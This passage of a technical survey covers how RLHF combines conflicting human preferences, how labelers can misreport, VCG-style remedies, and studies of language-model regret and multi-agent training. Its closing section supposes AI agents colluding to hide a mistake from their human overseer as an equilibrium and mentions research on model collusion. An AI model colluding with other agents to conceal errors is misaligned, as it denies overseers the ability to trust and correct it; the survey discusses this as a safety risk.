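GPT-4 simulated the labelers in their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model. When two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted their preferences with 67 and 70 percent accuracy. At a ratio of ten to one, accuracy was 72 percent for the majority and 42 percent for the minority, worse than guessing. For one pair of groups, the MaxMin model beat the starting model 57.5 percent of the time by the majority's standards and 60 percent by the minority's. The model trained on the ten-to-one data did so 55 and 45 percent of the time.

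The majority lost nothing here, which suggests that the two groups' wishes were compatible. In a smaller test, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a review can be both. The results are weaker evidence about groups that want opposite things.

MaxMin also differs from Park and colleagues' rule at minus infinity. Park and colleagues take the minimum across groups for each answer separately, while Chakraborty and colleagues take the minimum of the groups' expected rewards. Suppose answer A gives two groups rewards of 1 and 0, answer B gives them 0 and 1, and a compromise C gives both 0.4. Taking the minimum for each answer selects C. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, MaxMin would choose A half the time and B half the time, because each group's expected reward is then 0.5. Some people would find that fairer, though one group gets a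 reward of 0 each time.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, present average, Nash and egalitarian rules side by side. Their main concern is keeping each group's preferences separate until someone chooses a rule. In their example, half the population gives answers A, B and C rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. Pooled comparisons rank the three answers equally, but the Nash and egalitarian rules both select B, the compromise.

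Even this example depends on the constants. If the second half's rewards all rise by 1, the egalitarian rule picks A, the first half's favourite. One version of the Nash rule avoids this problem by measuring each person's rewards from their own worst answer, but the result then depends too much on that answer. In the X/Y example, the winner can depend on the rewards for an added answer Z that nobody likes. If all three people give Z a reward of −2, X beats Y by 16 to 15.6. If they give it −1.5, Y beats X by 8 to 6.1.

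Zhong and colleagues take the groups and their weights as given. Choosing them is a major decision under an egalitarian rule, because a group of ten people can count as much as a group of ten thousand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns of a separate problem, that labels from an unrepresentative pool of contractors don't reflect society's preferences, whatever rule merges them. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies a welfare rule before the data is collected, to decide whose feedback a developer should pay to collect.

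### Majorities, and keeping disagreement visible

Nash learning from human feedback uses the shares of people who prefer one answer to another instead of rewards, so constants added to rewards don't affect it. It treats training as a game between two models, each trained to produce the answer that more people prefer, and the goal is a model that no opponent can beat on average. Halpern and colleagues report that its worst-case loss of average reward is about as small as any method can achieve from one anonymous comparison per person. Majority preferences can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and the trained model then mixes the three answers. But if one answer beats every other, the model always gives that one, apart from the effect of any penalty for drift, so when people split 60/40 between two answers, it never gives the one that the 40 percent prefer.

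Supporters of pluralistic alignment want systems to preserve such disagreements. Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to do this using a set of reward models that represent different views. A system can show several answers together, draft a statement that people with different views could accept, let users pick the view they want, or choose among the models at random. Random choice would give A to 60 percent of users and B to 40 percent. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) also argues for preserving disagreement, because when several answers to a prompt are acceptable, the aggregation method determines which interpretations a model can learn from.

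Methods for combining conflicting preferences may not suit every disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns against mistaking answers that people make up on the spot for real differences in values. In its simulations with few labelers per prompt, keeping only the more consistent labelers reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 17 prompts.

Pluralism, like personalization, cannot settle shared outcomes such as whether a forum keeps a post. A system that shows several answers also needs a rule for which views to include, and the people whose views are at stake have reason to try to influence that rule.

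## When the people giving feedback, or the models, act strategically

Park and colleagues illustrate the incentive to exaggerate with the minimum rule (α = −∞), which gives each answer the lowest share that any labeler gave it and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. In their example, one labeler's true opinion of two answers is (0.6, 0.4), and everyone else's is (0.2, 0.8). If everyone reports honestly, the lowest shares are 0.2 and 0.4, which rescale to (1/3, 2/3). If the first labeler instead reports (13/15, 2/15), the lowest shares are 0.2 and 2/15, which rescale to (0.6, 0.4), that labeler's true opinion.

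The lie works equally well against two honest labelers or a thousand, because the labeler who likes an answer least determines its share. The plain average is much harder to manipulate in a large group. With 1,000 labelers, raising one report from 0.6 to 1 moves the average by only 0.0004. A rule that protects a lone dissenter can also let one liar change the result a lot, so the choice of α affects honesty as well as fairness.

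### Charging labelers for their influence

As a remedy, Park and colleagues propose adapting the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism from auction theory. The developer chooses the pool with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports. Each labeler then pays for the loss that their report causes the others, which is the others' total distance from the chosen pool minus what it would have been without that labeler's report.

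At α = 1, the distance from a report P to a pool p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over answers of P(A) × ln(P(A)/p(A)), and the nearest pool is the ordinary average. Suppose three people put 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 on the first answer. The first person's costs depend on what they report:

| Report | Pool | Distance from true opinion | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.382 | 0 | 0.382 |
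| 0.6 (honest) | 0.33 | 0.148 | 0.087 | 0.236 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.081 | 0.183 | 0.264 |
| 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.036 | 0.310 | 0.346 |

Exaggerating brings the pool closer to the first person's opinion, but the charge rises faster than the distance falls. Honesty is best because each person's total cost equals the pool's distance from their true opinion plus its distance from the others' reports, minus an amount they can't influence. The developer picks the pool that minimizes the sum of its distances from the reports. Someone who reports honestly therefore gets the pool that minimizes their own total cost, whatever the others report.

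Park and colleagues give a matching distance for other values of α, but the formula only works when α is finite. It therefore doesn't cover the minimum rule in their example of misreporting.

In the example, the person with the unusual opinion pays 0.087 and the other two pay about 0.019 each. The system is meant to handle disagreement, but its design charges dissenters more because they move the pool further from what the others want.

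### What the guarantee assumes

The charge has to be in the same units as the distance, so the developer needs to know how much money a given distance is worth to each labeler. If the first person cares twice as much about the pool as the developer assumes, reporting 1.0 already gives them a slightly smaller loss than reporting honestly (0.381 against 0.384). An activist with strong views could decide that the influence is worth the charge.

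The developer also has to measure distance from what people care about. The mechanism makes them honest if they care about the pool, but they may care about the trained model's behavior instead. With the same starting model and weak penalty for drift as in the 60/40 example (β = 0.1), a pool of 1/3 produces a model that gives the first answer about 0.1 percent of the time. The first person can raise this to about 21 percent by falsely reporting 1.0. If this person measures distance from the model's behavior, the total cost is 3.57 for honesty and 0.67 for the lie. At least in this simple case, the problem disappears with β = 1 because the model then matches the pool.

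Collusion is another weakness. If the two people who hold 0.2 both report 0.1, each one's total cost falls from about 0.063 to 0.046. The first person, who told the truth, then pays 0.172 instead of 0.087.

Finally, someone needs the power to charge the people who give feedback. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could do it through taxes, or that a company such as OpenAI could adjust what it pays labelers. Adjusting pay seems feasible for contractors. It seems harder with users who rate answers for free, because they could stop, and those with unusual opinions would have the most reason to. Neither of the paper's experiments tests the mechanism, so there is no evidence yet of how real labelers would respond.

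### Honesty from comparisons, medians and weights

Most developers collect comparisons rather than percentages. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025) show how to calculate VCG payments from pairwise choices, using the Bradley–Terry model to estimate each person's costs. Because of estimation errors, people can still profit from lying, but the possible gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K comparisons per person. The method avoids the problem of comparing one person's rewards with another's by assuming that the planner knows how consistently each person chooses. The test was a numerical study of an electricity market, so it provides little evidence about labelers and chatbots.

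In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) say that payments are often impractical and look for ways to get honest feedback without them. They prove that a single strategic labeler can make the policy learned by one of Zhong and colleagues' methods almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the labeler does this by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. Labelers can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF too.

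They also prove that, without payments or further assumptions, any method under which honesty is always best for the labelers can achieve only 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case, where k is the number of labelers. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which leaves two basic kinds of truthful rule, one that always follows the same labeler and one that always chooses between the same two answers. The first may ignore nine out of ten labelers, and the second may exclude an answer that everyone likes.

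Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this by assuming that a policy can adjust each relevant feature independently. They then take the median of the labelers' estimated weights on each feature, with a cautious allowance for estimation error. Medians discourage lying because they ignore how far a minority's views differ from the majority's. In the example above, the median of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 is 0.2, and it stays there if the first person reports 1.0. It would also stay there if 1.0 were that person's true opinion.

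The resulting method is approximately truthful, and it approaches the best policy as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow. One term in the error bound is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of labelers and n is the number of comparisons per labeler. Adding labelers can therefore make the guarantee worse unless each one also supplies many more comparisons.

Another approach pays people based on how their answers relate to others' answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points to older schemes of this kind, such as the Bayesian truth serum, which can reward honest opinions even when there is no correct answer to check them against. These schemes suit labelers who mainly want to be paid, but someone who wants to change the model may accept lower pay to do it.

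*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes adjusting labelers' influence from round to round instead of settling a payment for every question, which is expensive. This makes sense if the platform can eventually check a report, such as one about traffic. For matters of taste there may be nothing to check, and a system that scores people by their agreement with others could reduce the influence of honest minorities.

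### Regret and equilibrium

Adjusting weights over repeated rounds is a standard technique in online learning, the theory behind Zhang's work on language models in games. Its main measure is regret. If an agent takes action aₜ in round t and ℓₜ(a) is the loss from action a in that round, its regret after T rounds is

Regret(T) = Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a).

For example, an agent that loses 400 points over 100 rounds has a regret of 50 if playing the best single action every round would have lost 350. A "no-regret" algorithm can still have regret, but the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average per round approaches zero.

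When every player uses a no-regret algorithm, their average play over time approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This equilibrium is a lottery that a mediator could use to recommend an action to every player. The players know the lottery, and none of them could do better on average by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator and always play one fixed action while the others obey. Players using no-regret algorithms approach this equilibrium even without a mediator.

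### GPT-4's regrets and how to train them away

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the regret of GPT-4 and several other models. In the basic tests, a model chose probabilities for two actions, was told the loss for each action (between 0 and 10), and chose again. The prompts contained the history of losses but didn't tell the model to minimize regret. Some losses were random and others followed a linear or wave-like trend.

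In most cases, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds. GPT-4 sometimes did better than follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL), a standard no-regret algorithm that favors actions with good records without switching too sharply to the current leader. GPT-4o compared less well over 500 rounds, when it received running totals instead of the full history. With one kind of random loss, its regret grew roughly as the number of rounds to the power 0.85, compared with 0.60 for FTRL. Doubling the rounds would multiply regret by about 1.8 for GPT-4o and 1.5 for FTRL.

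The researchers also ran six standard games, including the prisoner's dilemma, 20 times each, along with 50 random three-player and 50 random four-player games. They showed each model only its own payoffs. The models' regret again grew slowly in most games and was often lower than that of the standard algorithms.

GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo failed on two harder loss sequences, where the tests couldn't rule out regret growing in proportion to the number of rounds. In one, the better action alternated, and the losses included some noise. GPT-4 had easily handled a cleaner alternating pattern, apparently by spotting it. In the other, an adversary saw the model's probabilities, then assigned a loss of 10 to the more likely action and 0 to the other. An agent that puts all its probability on one action each round loses 1,000 points over 100 rounds, while the better fixed action loses at most 500. Choosing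 each action with probability one half would limit the expected loss to 500.

To fix this, the researchers proposed "regret-loss", which trains a model to minimize regret directly, without examples of correct actions. Small transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained this way kept regret low on both sequences. For a simple one-layer model, the paper proves that minimizing regret-loss can lead to FTRL. The transformers' inputs and outputs were numbers, so the result doesn't show that the training would have fixed GPT-4.

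In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to models that reason in words. The model plays each scenario several times, and the trainer keeps the attempts with the lowest regret, fine-tunes the model on them, and repeats the process. The trainer must know the rewards to calculate regret, but the model doesn't need them later.

The gains were uneven. The researchers trained Gemma-2-9b on 25-round problems and tested it over 50 rounds with three actions. Its average regret fell from 28.5 to 12.1 on one type of reward but only from 20.6 to 20.5 on another. The trained model's average was lower than FTRL's on both, but its worst runs had regrets of 122 and 93, compared with about 55 and 50 for FTRL. In a harder setting, where the model was shown only the reward of the action it chose, Qwen3-8B's worst regret fell from 228 to 187,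 compared with 55 for the standard algorithm. The difference between the trained and untrained models' final regrets was not statistically significant (p = 0.28).

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) also used regret as a training signal. Imitating expert play didn't bring the models to a professional level, so the researchers tried rewards based on regrets from a poker-solving algorithm.

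It is unclear how well current frontier models do on these tests. Park and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, write that untrained language models still struggle with simple repeated decisions, but the studies they cite date from 2024 and 2025. They prove that, for one-layer models that output probabilities, a known no-regret algorithm is a stationary point of regret-loss, meaning that the training gradient there is zero. Training could therefore end at that algorithm, but won't necessarily reach it.

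### Training models to work together

Low regret concerns how well each agent does for itself. In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) instead train several language models to solve problems together. The models answer a question separately, read one another's answers, and revise their own over several turns. A separate verifier model estimates whether each answer is correct. Each model's reward includes the scores of later answers that its own answer may have influenced, so it can benefit from helping the others.

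The experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Without the training, discussion didn't reliably help. Three untrained copies of Phi-3 scored 67.7 percent on school mathematics problems in the first turn and 64.0 percent in the third. Copies trained to collaborate on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 67.7 to 72.0 percent on the same mathematics problems. Training on mathematics also helped on the sentence task, where third-turn accuracy was 50.7 percent, compared with 46.8 percent for the untrained models.

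This transfer suggests that the models learned something about using other models' answers. Models trained and tested on the mathematics problems scored about the same as the original when they answered alone (60.4 and 61.1 percent, against 60.9), which supports that explanation. Fine-tuning a model to imitate 1,280 examples of successful discussions cut third-turn accuracy by 11.4 percentage points, although larger models or more examples might give a different result.

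### Learning when people only rank the options

The work on regret assumes that agents see numerical losses or rewards, but people usually find it easier to rank options than to score them. In *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the learner sees only rankings, which follow the Plackett–Luce model with an adjustable amount of randomness.

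If rankings reflect only the current round, a learner cannot always achieve low regret. Suppose option A beats option B by 0.1 in nine rounds and loses by 1 in the tenth. With nearly deterministic rankings, A comes first nine times out of ten, even though always choosing B would have earned more. Liu and colleagues prove that for some sequences, no learner can achieve low regret even when the rankings are moderately random.

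Low regret becomes possible if people rank all the options by their average utility to date, provided that the rankings are random enough. The randomness helps because options with similar utilities swap places more often, so the rankings indicate how far ahead an option is as well as which one is ahead. If people rank only the options they have tried, the guarantee also requires utilities to change slowly enough. Slow change also makes low regret possible when people rank options by their utility in the current round. When every player in a repeated game uses the new algorithms, their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

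For human feedback, the hard case is therefore a stream of one-time raters whose tastes change unpredictably. Standard RLHF avoids this case by assuming stable preferences, so the impossibility result applies mainly to systems that keep learning from changing users.

### Low regret and the safety of interacting agents

A no-regret guarantee is useful for safety because it limits how much an adversary can exploit an agent, relative to the best fixed action. The language models in these studies don't have such a guarantee. They had low regret on particular tests, and the theorems about training apply to much simpler models.

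Low regret also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, even for the agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other agent gets 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other agent does, so agents with low regret end up defecting almost all the time and get about 1 point each instead of 3. This would count as a success in an evaluation that only measured regret.

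People outside the game may do even worse. If two agents both get higher payoffs by hiding a mistake from their human overseer, hiding it can be an equilibrium, because neither agent's payoff includes the overseer's loss. Better learning algorithms could help the agents reach that equilibrium. Zhang's project on collusion between language models is motivated by a similar concern. Training agents to collaborate also carries this kind of risk. Park, Han and their coauthors warn that their method could enable malicious agents to collaborate with others.

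In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2023), Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang study games in which players' actions change the situation they face next. They prove that even approximate coarse correlated equilibria are hard to compute if strategies can depend only on the current situation. This holds even with only two players who take turns, so safety arguments shouldn't assume that agents will quickly settle into a simple, predictable equilibrium.

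One possible response is to charge agents for the harm they cause others, as the VCG mechanism does with labelers. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that this fails for language models because their preferences change with the prompt, so an agent can sometimes gain by misreporting its preferences, no matter how the payments are set. The theorem drops VCG's assumption that each participant has fixed values, so it isn't surprising that the guarantee fails. The failure is still a practical problem, because whoever sets the charges would need to know what each agent is trying to achieve, and a new prompt could change that.
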